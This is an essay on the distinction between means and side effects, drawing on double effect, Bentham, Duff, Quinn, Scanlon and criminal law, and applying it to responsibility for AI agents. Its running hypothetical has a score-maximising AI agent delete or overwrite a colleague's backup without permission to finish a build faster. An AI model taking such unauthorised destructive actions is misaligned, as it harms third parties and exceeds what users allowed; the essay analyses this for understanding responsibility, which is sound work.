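# Deliberate steps and incidental by-products: how the distinction bears on responsibility for what AI systems do

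## What are means and side effects, and what forms of responsibility turn on them?

A means is something a person brings about because it helps to reach a goal. A side effect, or by-product, is another result of the same action, but it does not help to reach the goal. When a dentist drills a tooth to place a filling, the hole is a means and the noise is a side effect. Ethicists, lawyers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers all make this distinction, and they often use it to decide how much someone is responsible for.

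The distinction between means and side effects underlies the doctrine of double effect in ethics. Under this doctrine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of a good result when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. EU copyright law permits some temporary copies that are a transient or incidental part of a technical process. Some AI researchers subtract a side-effect penalty from an agent's reward, in proportion to how far the agent changes the world from a reference state. AI makes the distinction harder to apply, because building and running a model involves a great many copies that nobody examines individually, and because newer systems choose their own steps towards a goal. It is therefore important whether two people would classify the same step the same way, and who is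 responsible for a harm when it was a means and when it was a side effect.

### Ends, means, side effects and accidents

The end is what an action is finally for. Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) gives the classic classification, using the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred and wanted nothing further from it, the death was his end. If he killed the king to rob the body, the death was a means. If he aimed at the stag, saw that he was just as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, the death was a foreseen side effect. If the king's death never crossed his mind, or he thought there was no danger of it, the death was an accident, or unforeseen side effect.

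In all four stories, Tyrrel's arrow kills the same person. For Bentham, the stories differ in whether the prospect of the death was "one of the links in the chain of causes" that led Tyrrel to shoot. It was a link for the hater and the robber, while the man who aimed at the stag only knew about it and put up with it.

### Two ways to lose a backup

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running programs or changing files. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks this goal into steps: picking a destination, searching for rooms within the budget and booking the flights. Finding a room is an instrumental goal, meaning that the agent pursues it only because it helps with another goal. The agent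 came up with this instrumental goal itself, as the person asked only for the holiday.

Suppose an agent has to finish a software build (turning source code into a working program) on a computer with a full disk. The agent's designers give a finished build a score of 10. The disk also holds a backup that belongs to a colleague of the user.

In version A the only quick way to make room is to delete the backup. The agent deletes it, the build runs in the freed space, and the score is 10. The careful alternative is to compress the project's own files until the build fits. That takes longer, which lowers the score to 9, but the backup survives.

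In version B, the agent frees enough space for the build by deleting its own old files. The build then writes its output to a shared folder, where it overwrites the backup because the two files happen to have the same name. The score is again 10. The careful alternative here is to send the output to a slower network drive, which scores 9 and leaves the backup intact.

In both versions, the colleague loses the same file and the agent scores one point more than it would with the careful alternative. The versions differ only in the role of the loss. In version A the build finishes because the backup is gone, whereas in version B it would have finished even if the folder had been empty. The backup doesn't count towards the score in either version, so an agent that simply maximises its score takes the quick route both times.

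Calling the deletion in version A a means makes a causal claim, that removing the backup helped the build to finish, and a claim about the agent's attitude, that it removed the backup in order to help the build finish. The two claims are usually true together, but either can be true without the other. Suppose the agent in version A had misread the layout of the machine, and the backup was on a different disk. Deleting it would not have helped the build, but the agent would still have deleted it to free space. Or suppose the agent in version B had cleared out too few of its own files, and the build fitted only because overwriting the backup released some room. Losing the backup would then have helped the build, although the agent never counted on it.

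An engineer can settle the causal question by protecting the backup, rerunning the build, and seeing whether it fails. The question about attitude is harder because it concerns both what the actor was aiming at and what the actor foresaw, and it isn't obvious what would count as either for software.

### Whose purpose?

Whether something is a by-product depends on the purpose it is judged against. Sawdust is a by-product for a carpenter but raw material for a chipboard maker. An AI agent's step can be judged against at least three purposes: the agent's plan, the user's request and the developer's design.

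In version A, the deletion is a means in the agent's plan. It is also an unauthorised effect, a change that the user did not ask for or permit, because the user asked for a finished build and gave no permission to touch a colleague's files. The overwriting in version B is unauthorised too, so an unauthorised effect can be either a means or a side effect. The developer set out to make a system that finishes tasks, and losing this particular backup did nothing for that aim. For the developer, the loss is a by-product of having built a system that looks for quick routes. An effect can also be a means for the developer but not for the agent. If the developer has the system record every command so that staff can review what it did, the record is a means for the developer and plays no part in the agent's plan.

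"The developer" is a simplification. An AI pipeline is the sequence of technical steps, from collecting data through training to answering a query, that produces an AI system's output. The Law Commission divides development and deployment into seven stages: collecting and preparing data, training a model on it, designing the software around the model, fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular job), testing the system, releasing it, and monitoring it in use. Some stages repeat, and a different company may carry out each one. A copy that one company makes as a means to its own product may be of no interest to the company that handles the next stage.

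OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from the company, developers and users can conflict, so the rules include a "chain of command" for deciding which apply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also separates two ways an assistant can go wrong. It may misread what the user wants and delete all the files, or it may understand the task but make a mistake in carrying it out. OpenAI proposes to reduce the second risk partly by "controlling side effects". Version B looks like a mistake in execution. Version A is closer to a misreading, because the agent understood that the user wanted a build but wrongly assumed that this covered a colleague's files. To avoid misreadings, OpenAI advises noticing which actions rest on assumptions about the user's goals, and asking the user.

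### Causing harm, answering for it and paying for it

"Responsible" has several senses, and the line between means and side effects matters to only some of them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adapts a taxonomy from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Causal responsibility, the most general sense, means having brought something about, and events can have it as well as people. Moral responsibility means being the author of an outcome, or being open to blame for it. Legal liability means being open to a legal sanction, such as punishment or an order to pay compensation. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. On this account, an AI system can have tasks but no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

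Causing a harm is not enough for blame, but it is less clear whether it is always necessary. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as a condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), on responsibility for safety-critical AI, allows for vicarious responsibility, where one party answers for another's act without having causally contributed to it, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs.

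Causal responsibility does not depend on whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The usual legal test, as the Law Commission describes it, starts with whether the harm would have happened without the conduct in question. The backup would have survived without the deletion in version A and without the build in version B.

The distinction might matter for moral blame, but even there people can be to blame for side effects. A man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes him as poisoning the household intentionally without intending to. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), explains this by sorting foreseen effects into three kinds: those the actor acts in order to produce, those that give a reason against acting, and those that give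 no reason either way. If I cross a snowy lawn knowing that I will mark the snow, I normally don't have to account for the marks, but I do if there was a reason to leave the snow unmarked. Having to account for an effect doesn't by itself put me at fault, because I may have a good justification or excuse. In version B, nobody will want an explanation for the build warming the processor, but the colleague will want one for what happened to the backup.

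Duff finds that credit for an effect depends on whether one was aiming at it, but blame often doesn't. An employer who opens a factory in a poor town only because labour is cheap earns no credit for the jobs, even if the employer clearly foresaw them, but would be answerable for a harm foreseen just as clearly.

People disagree about what counts as a reason against acting, so different judges may not reach the same verdict. Duff imagines an examiner who fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will ruin the student's career. A critic demands a justification, and the examiner replies that an examiner's job is to judge the thesis and that the career is not a consideration at all. They agree on every fact, including what the examiner foresaw, but disagree about whether there is anything to justify. Whether the examiner failed the thesis *in order to* ruin the career is a different question, because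 the answer depends on the examiner's own reasons and not on what the critic thinks an examiner should care about.

### The states of mind that law distinguishes

Criminal law draws finer distinctions between the actor's attitudes. Because an AI system has no legal personality, the knowledge or intention that counts is a person's, as the Law Commission stresses. The discussion below therefore assumes a human engineer in place of the agent. Its definitions of recklessness and negligence follow the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes in American states.

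- Direct intent is acting in order to bring a result about, as an end or as a means. The engineer in version A deletes the backup with direct intent.
- Oblique intent is acting while virtually certain that a result will follow, without aiming at it. The engineer in version B has it if she has seen the backup in the folder, knows that the build will overwrite it, and starts the build anyway.
- Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She knows that colleagues keep files in that folder under similar names, and doesn't look.
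- Negligence is failing to notice such a risk when one should have noticed it. It never occurs to her that the folder might hold anyone else's files, and a reasonable engineer would have checked.
- Strict liability is liability without fault. No state of mind has to be proved, and taking care is not in itself a defence.

Of these, only direct intent depends on whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Oblique intent applies to side effects by definition, but the law usually uses it to treat a side effect that the actor was sure of as if the actor had aimed at it. On murder in English law, the House of Lords said in *R v Woollin* (1998) that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Lawyers still disagree about whether a jury must find intent in such a case or is only allowed to. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, added that "intent" need not mean exactly the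 same thing throughout the criminal law.

The *Model Penal Code* distinguishes acting "purposely", where the result is the person's conscious object, from acting "knowingly", where the person is aware that the result is practically certain. But proof of purpose also satisfies any requirement of knowledge, recklessness or negligence, so the line between means and side effect can decide guilt only for offences that require purpose. For other offences, guilt depends on how likely the actor thought the harm was.

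Where to set that threshold is a matter of choice. Tyrrel had an even chance of hitting the king, which Bentham counted as oblique intention but which would be recklessness at most under the virtual-certainty test. Duff sees a case for saying that people intentionally bring about what they foresee as probable, but leaves the question open.

The colleague with the lost backup is more likely to bring a civil claim than to call the police, and the distinction between means and side effects matters even less in a negligence claim. To win, the colleague must show that someone owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a foreseeable kind, meaning a kind that a reasonable person in their position would have expected as a risk of what they were doing. The law firm CMS notes in its *UKJT consultation*, on a draft statement about AI harms under English law, that without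 negligence, or a contract that promised a particular result, whoever suffers a loss usually bears it. The main exception is strict liability for defective products, which covers AI built into a tangible product and may not cover software on its own. Foreseeability does not require anyone to have predicted the exact mechanism. If losing other people's files is a foreseeable risk of letting an agent work on a full disk, it is foreseeable whether the agent deletes them to free space or overwrites them while doing something else.

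## Why might harm used as a means be worse than harm caused as a side effect?

The distinction between means and side effects rarely affects the outcome of a criminal case, and almost never that of a negligence claim. Under the doctrine of double effect, however, it can determine whether an act is permissible. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine to reconcile a strict ban on killing with the fact that soldiers, surgeons and people defending themselves sometimes do things they know will kill someone. Some secular philosophers now defend versions of the doctrine that don't include the strict ban.

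### Killing in self-defence

The usual starting point is an article by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*. Augustine had held that private people may not kill to save their own lives. Aquinas answers that one act can have two effects when the person intends only one of them. Someone who fights off an attacker may both save their own life and kill the attacker. If they intend only to save themselves, Aquinas thinks the act is lawful, because an act gets its moral character from what the person intends.

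The defender's force must also be in proportion to the end, so using more violence than necessary is unlawful even with a good intention. In the next article, on killing by chance, Aquinas adds that someone who causes a death while doing something lawful is innocent only if they took due care. His example is the biblical Lamech, who in the traditional commentary killed a man after mistaking him for a wild beast. Aquinas holds Lamech guilty of homicide because he was careless, even though he never meant to kill a man.

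Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas was stating the modern doctrine of double effect. Some early commentators, and Vicente Alonso in 1937, took "intend" in his passage on self-defence to cover only a person's ultimate end. On that reading, defenders may choose the attacker's death as a means as long as they don't want it for its own sake. The modern doctrine would forbid this. The Jesuit theologian Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), disagrees because Aquinas, in the same article, allows soldiers and officers of the law to "intend" a death if they refer it to the common good. That death is a means to the common good, so "intend" has to cover means as well.

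### Four conditions and two bombers

Mangan also gives the standard modern formulation. A person may do something that they foresee will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions all hold:

- The action is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

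Philosophers usually test the conditions on a pair of bomber pilots. In McMahan's version, from *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), the two pilots do exactly the same thing. Each is fighting in a just war and bombs a military facility, which destroys both the facility and the children's hospital next to it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants to kill the children so that the enemy government will surrender out of fear. He bombs the facility only because that is the best way to cause an explosion big enough to demolish the hospital.

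Whether an action is good or neutral in itself depends on how one describes it. Both pilots bomb a military facility, which is a legitimate act of war. But Roughley points out in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* (2007) that almost any action is neutral if described as a mere bodily movement, so he proposes describing it as the person intended it. The tactical bomber then meets the condition because he is destroying a military facility, while the terror bomber fails it because he is destroying a hospital full of children.

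The terror bomber also fails the conditions on intention and means. He may regret the deaths, and like the tactical bomber, he ultimately aims to win the war, but he plans to do so by killing the children. The tactical bomber's plan would still work if the hospital weren't there.

Roughley argues that the condition on means is redundant. Suppose the enemy surrenders only because the children died, although the tactical bomber never counted on that. If the condition on means were purely about causes, the bombing would be impermissible because the deaths helped to end the war, but it would have been permissible if it had achieved nothing. That is absurd, so the condition has to be about the bomber's plan. But then it rules out only what the condition on intention already rules out.

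The tactical bomber's attack can still be wrong if the harm is disproportionate. If the facility is a minor fuel store and there are two hundred children in the hospital, he must not drop the bombs, even though he intends the children no harm. People are likely to disagree about where the limit lies, because the doctrine includes no method for weighing a fuel store against a child's life. Mangan, who defends the doctrine, concedes that moralists often apply it to identical cases and reach opposite conclusions.

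### Walzer's added duty

A pilot could meet all four conditions as Mangan states them without doing anything to protect the children. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that this makes the doctrine too lenient. Luban, who defends a version of Walzer's view in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), explains that soldiers could otherwise escape blame just by concentrating on the military target and doing what they were going to do anyway. For Walzer, soldiers must intend *not* to harm civilians, which requires taking precautions even at some risk to themselves.

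Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars in case German soldiers were hiding there. Richards worried that civilians might be inside, so he shouted a warning first, even though any Germans in the cellar could then have come out shooting. Throwing the grenades without a warning might well have met the four conditions, since Richards was targeting enemy soldiers and killing civilians would not have helped him. Walzer nevertheless thinks we should expect a soldier to shout a warning, rather than consider it heroic.

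For the tactical bomber, the same duty might mean flying lower. In the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft bombed from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which reportedly made the bombing less precise and killed more civilians. By Luban's figures, NATO had no combat deaths, and its air strikes killed more than a thousand civilians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that the customary law of war also requires attackers to give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances prevent it, a duty that philosophers' bomber examples never mention.

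It is much less clear how much risk the pilot has to accept. The law requires soldiers to do everything "feasible" to avoid civilian deaths, but Luban notes that it doesn't define the word. Ordinary language doesn't settle the matter either, because how we describe the pilot depends on what we already expect of soldiers. We say a pilot who stays high is pushing danger onto children if we expect soldiers to take risks for civilians, and we call a pilot who flies low a hero if we expect soldiers to protect themselves first. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin have argued that soldiers owe less to enemy civilians outside their control than to their own side's civilians. Walzer and Luban reject this, so people who agree that there is a duty of care can still disagree about how much is owed to whom.

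### Making someone serve your purpose

The same children die in both cases, and both pilots know that they will, so we still need a reason to think the terror bomber's act is worse. Quinn offers one in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989). Both pilots harm the children, but only the terror bomber also presumes that they are "available" for his purposes. The tactical bomber gives their lives too little weight to stop him, which may be bad enough, but their presence does not help him achieve his aim.

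Quinn therefore replaces the distinction between intended and foreseen harm with one between direct and indirect agency. In direct agency, someone deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves a purpose, and that involvement contributes to their harm. In indirect agency, the person either intends nothing for the victims or intends something for them that doesn't contribute to their harm.

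One reason for this definition is the closeness problem. A terror bomber could claim that he only needs the victims to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders, and that their actual deaths are a side effect. McMahan explains in an earlier paper, *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), that Quinn's version still condemns him, because he certainly intends the explosion to hit them.

On Quinn's version, direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency that does equal harm, but it can still be justified. If saving a hundred lives were only just enough to justify twenty deaths as a side effect, it would not be enough to justify twenty deaths as a means, although saving many more might be.

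The broad definition also covers acts that seem acceptable. Someone who shoots an attacker in self-defence is deliberately involving the attacker in what saves the defender. Self-defence, which Aquinas wanted to justify, therefore counts as direct agency and needs a separate justification. Summoning a juror also counts, because the court uses her and restricts her liberty. Quinn deals with cases like the juror's by counting direct agency against an act only if the victim would have a right against that treatment whatever the intention behind it.

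McMahan objects that Quinn's restricted version permits too much. Suppose a man asks his rich uncle to go out in the rain and close the car windows, and lightning kills the uncle. In one case, the nephew knew of a one-in-a-million risk and ignored it. In another, he sent his uncle out hoping lightning would kill him, because he wanted the inheritance. The uncle has no right not to be asked, so Quinn's version treats both requests the same. McMahan thinks the second is clearly worse, and concludes that intention can matter even when nobody's rights are at stake.

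But one could agree that the second nephew is a much worse person and still doubt that he did anything he wasn't allowed to do. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon raise this doubt about the whole doctrine.

### Looking inward

Thomson, whom McMahan quotes in the 2009 paper, imagines a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs. Under the doctrine, the answer seems to depend on what he would be intending. Thomson finds this "queer" because the pilot should be thinking about the facility, the children and the war, and it would be odd for him to settle the question by examining his own state of mind.

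In another of Thomson's examples, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may surely give it to her, despite his intention. Similarly, suppose a dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill. If it is permissible to give the drug, a doctor who dislikes the patient may give it too. Otherwise the patient would have to wait for a different doctor to come on duty.

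Scanlon develops the objection in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* (2000). We can use a moral principle to decide what to do, or to criticise how somebody else decided. Suppose I break a promise for profit. A critic may say that I was wrong to treat the profit as a good enough reason. But the act was wrong because I had promised, and I should have been thinking about the promise beforehand. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon calls the appeal of double effect "illusory", and Lillehammer's review, *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, traces the supposed illusion to a confusion between two questions of this kind, one about what to do and the other about how somebody decided.

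Scanlon must then explain what is wrong with terror bombing. He answers that the principles of war permit deadly force only for a military objective, with adequate precautions and proportionate civilian losses. Unlike destroying a munitions plant, frightening the public by killing civilians is not a military objective, so a raid on a residential district with no military target is impermissible whatever the pilot intends.

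The answer is different for McMahan's terror bomber, who hits a real military target. Scanlon holds that a raid that destroys a plant and also demoralises the public is permissible if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone. So the terror bomber may drop his bombs if the tactical bomber may. Scanlon can still condemn the way the terror bomber reasons, and blame him for it. In Wołk's summary of Scanlon's later view, whether an act is permissible, what it expresses and whether someone is to blame for it are separate matters.

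### What each side has to concede

McMahan replies that people who ask whether they may do something usually haven't formed an intention yet, so they have none to find by looking inward. The terror bomber is an exception because he already has a reason for dropping the bombs. We can tell him that this reason doesn't justify killing children and that he must not act on it. That advice isn't odd, and Thomson agrees that the reason doesn't justify the killing.

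The case of Alfred is less damaging than it looks, because whether he may give his wife the cure has no single answer. McMahan distinguishes what is permissible given the facts, given the available evidence and given what the person believes. Alfred may do it given the facts, but not given his belief that he is poisoning her.

Scanlon also argues that people cannot choose what to see as a reason, so morality can't require them to act for the right one. McMahan answers that the doctrine only requires people to avoid acting for *wrongful* reasons. Someone who refrains from stealing only because they are afraid of prison has an unimpressive reason, but not a wrongful one. McMahan also thinks that responsible people can work out by deliberating which reasons are acceptable, and decide to act on those.

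Holton responds to the demand to look outward by discussing moral resolutions. After a terrorist attack, people may be tempted by policies, such as torture, that they would have rejected when calmer. Someone who expects their judgement to fail like this has good reason to resolve in advance never to do certain things.

The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that the terror bomber's victims can't object to his intention, because it makes no difference to what happens to them. McMahan's most forceful reply is that this argument would also imply that killing someone is no worse than letting them die, which most critics reject unless they judge acts by their results alone. Suppose a murderer is about to kill a man, and I may stand aside because saving him would badly injure me. It still seems wrong for me to shoot the man myself so that surgeons can use his organs, although he would have died at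 the same moment anyway. If it matters to him that I kill him rather than let him die, it may also matter to him whether I use his death.

Philosophers disagree about the cases, so the cases don't settle the dispute. In a familiar example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think she may. Thomson adds a stretch of track that loops back to the five, so that diverting the trolley saves them only if it hits the one person and stops. She thinks an extra bit of track can't make a moral difference, so diverting the trolley is still permissible, even though hitting the one is now a means. McMahan thinks diverting it in this case is almost the same as pushing someone in front of it. According to Moschella, Uwe Steinhoff finds that the supposed moral difference disappears in pairs of cases that differ only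 in intention.

The critics have to accept that McMahan's terror bomber does nothing impermissible if the tactical bomber may do the same. They also need a principle that explains why some benefits of a death can justify causing it and others cannot, and Scanlon admits that his account of this is incomplete. In a 2016 doctoral thesis, Markoč finds flaws in several standard arguments that intention is irrelevant, and concludes that the best evidence for this view is that nobody has managed to justify why intention matters.

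Defenders of the distinction still lack an agreed justification for it. Quinn's is the best candidate, but its restricted form doesn't cover cases like the nephew who hoped for lightning. Defenders may also have to accept that intention matters mostly to the person acting. McMahan imagines a commander who must choose between an incompetent pilot with good intentions and a skilled one who would bomb the same facility in order to kill the children. McMahan thinks the skilled pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may send him.

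### An unintended harm still needs a justification

People often take double effect to mean that a harm is excused if it was only a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this reading. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor only wants to relieve the pain and merely foresees the death. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry adds that the available alternatives matter too. If doctors once had a good enough reason to risk hastening a dying patient's death with painkillers, they lose it when they can control the pain without that risk. (Specialists now regard it as a myth that opioids, properly used, tend to hasten death.)

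Using harm as a means is sometimes permissible. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life harms the patient as a means, and so does a dentist who prods a patient's teeth to find the one that hurts.

Roughley thinks that the idea that side effects are excused also rests on a confusion, and that writers such as Thomas Nagel confuse two claims. The first is that an act is more likely to be permissible if the harm was a side effect. The second is that someone who acted impermissibly is less responsible for the harm if it was a side effect. Roughley thinks both are false. In his view, responsibility depends on how likely the person thought the harm was, so a pilot who is certain that the children will die is no less responsible because he was aiming at something else.

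The dispute over intention makes little practical difference in the tactical bomber's case. Suppose he could have flown lower at a small risk to himself and killed half as many children. He has failed in Walzer's duty and has not taken the precautions that Scanlon's principle requires. He has to answer for the deaths he could have prevented, even though they were side effects.

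## What test tells a means from a side effect?

Both sides in the dispute over double effect assume that we can tell which deaths were a means. This is easy with the two pilots because the story includes each pilot's plan, although Di Nucci objects in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that the usual version doesn't fully specify the pilots' psychologies. In real cases we have to work out the plan, and philosophers have proposed several tests for doing so.

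These tests were designed for people. To apply them to the lost backup case, we can assume that the agent writes out its plan and reasons before it acts, and that what it writes is accurate.

### Would the plan have failed?

Under Duff's failure test, an actor intended an effect if the action would have failed, at least partly, without it. Otherwise, the effect was at most a foreseen side effect. Duff's example is Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his Fenian friends escape. The explosion killed twelve people living nearby, and a court convicted him of murder because he must have known that the bomb was likely to kill. In Duff's view, Barrett didn't intend the deaths even if he foresaw them, because he wanted a hole in the wall and would still have had one if nobody had died.

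What counts as failure depends on the actor's reasons. Duff discusses a man who is desperate to leave London and boards a plane to Manchester, a city he dislikes. If he took the plane only because it was the first available, landing at Luton would suit him just as well, so he doesn't intend to go to Manchester. If he chose it because Manchester was on his best escape route, he does intend to go there, despite his dislike.

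The test gives the expected answers for the pilots, since only the terror bomber's plan needs the children to die. It also seems to work for the backup, since only the build in version A needs the backup to be gone.

Pruss (2020), in *The possibility test for intentions*, gives a precise version that philosophers often use. If it is logically possible for an action with a given intention to succeed fully without some effect, then the effect isn't part of that intention. If the effect were part of the intention, it would be part of it in every possible situation where someone acts on that intention, and the action could never fully succeed without it. But something can be true in every possible case of full success without being intended. For example, seven is a prime number in every possible case of successful bombing, but no pilot intends that.

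The trouble is deciding what counts as full success. Suppose the terror bomber's bombs fail to explode, but the enemy surrenders the same afternoon for another reason. He has achieved his end without any deaths. We can say his action wasn't fully successful only if we already know the deaths were part of his plan.

Jonathan Bennett, in his 1980 lectures *Morality and Consequences*, avoids this by asking about the actor's beliefs. In his version, the tactical bomber's target is a factory. He asks whether the pilot would have been less likely to go through with the raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of the pilot's other beliefs we change at the same time.

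- If we change nothing else, both pilots still fly. The terror bomber still believes that the raid will lower morale, even though he now believes that nobody will die.
- If we change everything that is causally connected with the deaths, neither pilot flies. The tactical bomber is sure that he can't destroy the factory without killing civilians, so if he expects no deaths he must also expect the factory to survive.
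- If we change only his beliefs about what the deaths would lead to, the pilots differ. The terror bomber no longer expects morale to fall, so he stays at home. The tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory, so he flies.

Bennett concludes that we should change only the beliefs about what the deaths would lead to. Version B needs the same care if the agent knows that its output and the backup have the same name. If it believed that the backup would survive, it could infer that the build wouldn't write its output. It would then have no reason to start the build, but that doesn't make the overwriting a means. The test therefore requires us to know what the actor thought would cause what, as well as what the actor wanted.

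Simpler tests don't distinguish the two pilots. We can't just ask whether the actor would be glad to hear of the effect, because the tactical bomber would also be glad to hear that many civilians had died, since it would be evidence that his bombs had hit the factory. Nor can we ask whether the actor would prefer to avoid the effect, since both pilots would rather get what they want without killing anyone. Bennett thinks his own version does identify a real difference between the pilots, but he can't see why it should matter morally.

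### What the actor plans around

Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. An intention to bring about a result then has three roles:

- It sets a problem for further planning. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children, which may include finding out when the hospital is full.
- It rules out conflicting plans. Suppose he is also thinking of moving troops into the area, but the enemy would respond by evacuating the hospital. He can't adopt both plans.
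- It makes the actor track the result and adjust. If the children move to another building, he changes his target.

The deaths play none of these roles for the tactical bomber. He doesn't have to work out how to kill the children, he is free to move the troops, and if the hospital empties he bombs the facility anyway. He may still think about the children a great deal. Bratman's version of this pilot, in a passage reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, has "worried a lot" about the deaths and decided that the military gain outweighs them. He treats the deaths as a reason against bombing, but he does not plan to bring them about.

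In version A, the agent has to find the backup and check that it has permission to delete it. It can't also adopt a plan that restores deleted files to the same disk. If another program puts the backup back before the build finishes, the agent must delete it again or find space elsewhere. In version B, the agent doesn't have to work out anything about the backup, and if someone rescues the file under a new name, the build continues.

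Bennett points out that tracking doesn't distinguish the pilots for most of the mission. The tactical bomber also has to overcome political resistance to the raid, get past the defences and fix his bomb-aiming equipment, and everything he does keeps him on a path that leads to the civilians' deaths. The pilots would behave differently only if either the deaths or the military result happened without the other, for example if the factory was destroyed but the civilians survived in the rubble. The terror bomber would then have a reason to drop another bomb. If everything goes as expected, neither pilot has anything to adjust. To use Bratman's roles as a test, we therefore have to know what the actor would have done in situations that may never have arisen.

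### Asking the actor why

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), starts from the actor's reasons. As Bennett summarises her view, what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain what they do. *An Anscombian Account of Intentional Action* describes how she brings out these reasons with a special sense of the question "Why?" The terror bomber drops the bombs to kill the children, and he kills the children to frighten the government. If we ask the tactical bomber why he is killing the children, he can give no purpose and can only say that they are next to the facility.

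In version A, the agent can say that it deleted the backup to free space, and freed space so that the build would fit. In version B, it can say why it wrote its output to the shared folder, but it had no purpose in overwriting the backup.

People may lie about their reasons, or try to choose convenient ones. Roughley recalls Pascal's complaint that the Jesuits could make almost any action permissible by redirecting the intention behind it. Anscombe thought it nonsense to deny that you intend the means you take to your chosen end. A terror bomber who tells himself that he is only thinking about peace hasn't changed his plan.

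Her principle helps only if we know what the means is. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, gives the example of someone who pushes a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The pusher clearly intends the man to land in front of the trolley and stop it. But it isn't clear that hurting him is part of the means, because the pusher would be delighted if the man got up unharmed.

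### Why the terror bomber doesn't need anyone to die

We can describe a means so narrowly that the harm it involves counts as a side effect. This is called the closeness problem, and Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect was meant to avoid it. Bennett gives the example of a politician who wants to stop a trade union from calling a strike in December. He plans to break the union up into quarrelling local branches for a month. He is sure that it will never recover, but he wouldn't mind if it recovered in January. Under Bennett's test, he intends the union to be out of action for a month and merely foresees that it will stay that way.

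Destroying the union means putting it out of action both during December and permanently afterwards. Bennett assumes that you intend a combination of two things only if you intend both of them. The politician intends only to put the union out of action for December, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, although he knows that he will. That seems an acceptable description of him.

The same reasoning supports the terror bomber's claim that he needs the civilians only to seem dead. Their bodies must stop working long enough for people to believe they are dead, and that belief must last until it has helped to end the war. His plan would still have worked if they all came back to life after the surrender. So he intends the civilians to be lifeless for a while, and their deaths are a foreseen side effect. Similarly, an arsonist who burns down a building for the insurance needs it to be in ashes only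 until the company pays.

The other tests have the same problem. The terror bomber has no reason to plan for the civilians to stay dead after the war, and if we ask him why he wants them dead permanently, he can truthfully say that he doesn't.

Being certain of an effect isn't enough for intending it, or the tactical bomber would intend the deaths too. So the terror bomber's knowledge that the dead never come back doesn't by itself show that he intends their deaths. Gilbert Harman suggested instead that if someone has never distinguished between killing people and making them lifeless for a while, we shouldn't say that he intends one without the other. Bennett replies that a passing thought is enough to draw the distinction, for instance if the arsonist imagines the fire reversing itself after the insurance company has paid. Even hearing Bennett's test question might be enough, so whether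 a terror bomber intends the deaths could depend on whether he has heard it.

Philippa Foot had already noticed the problem in a case quoted in *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993). A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers behind him while the water rises. They have a stick of dynamite. If they used it, they could say that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thinks defenders of double effect would be right to reject this excuse, but would find it hard to say how close a harm must be to someone's aim to count as part of it.

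The agent in version A has a similar excuse. It needed free space but didn't need the data to be gone. If the colleague had copied the backup to another disk a minute earlier, the deletion would have freed the same amount of space and the build would have run. So removing the file from the disk was a means, but the colleague's loss of the data was a side effect, as in version B. The excuse is more natural here than in the terror bomber's case, because copying a file before deleting the original is routine, while the bomber has no realistic way to make a city full of people look dead while keeping them alive.

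Two engineers could therefore apply the failure test correctly to version A and disagree. The answer is yes if one asks whether the agent deleted the file in order to make room, but no if the other asks whether it destroyed the colleague's data in order to make room.

### Treating inseparable effects as one

*Plans and their Accomplishment* offers a simple reply to Bennett. The terror bomber has chosen to make the civilians seem dead *by* making them dead, so he does intend their deaths. The essay concedes that this reply won't answer more sophisticated cases.

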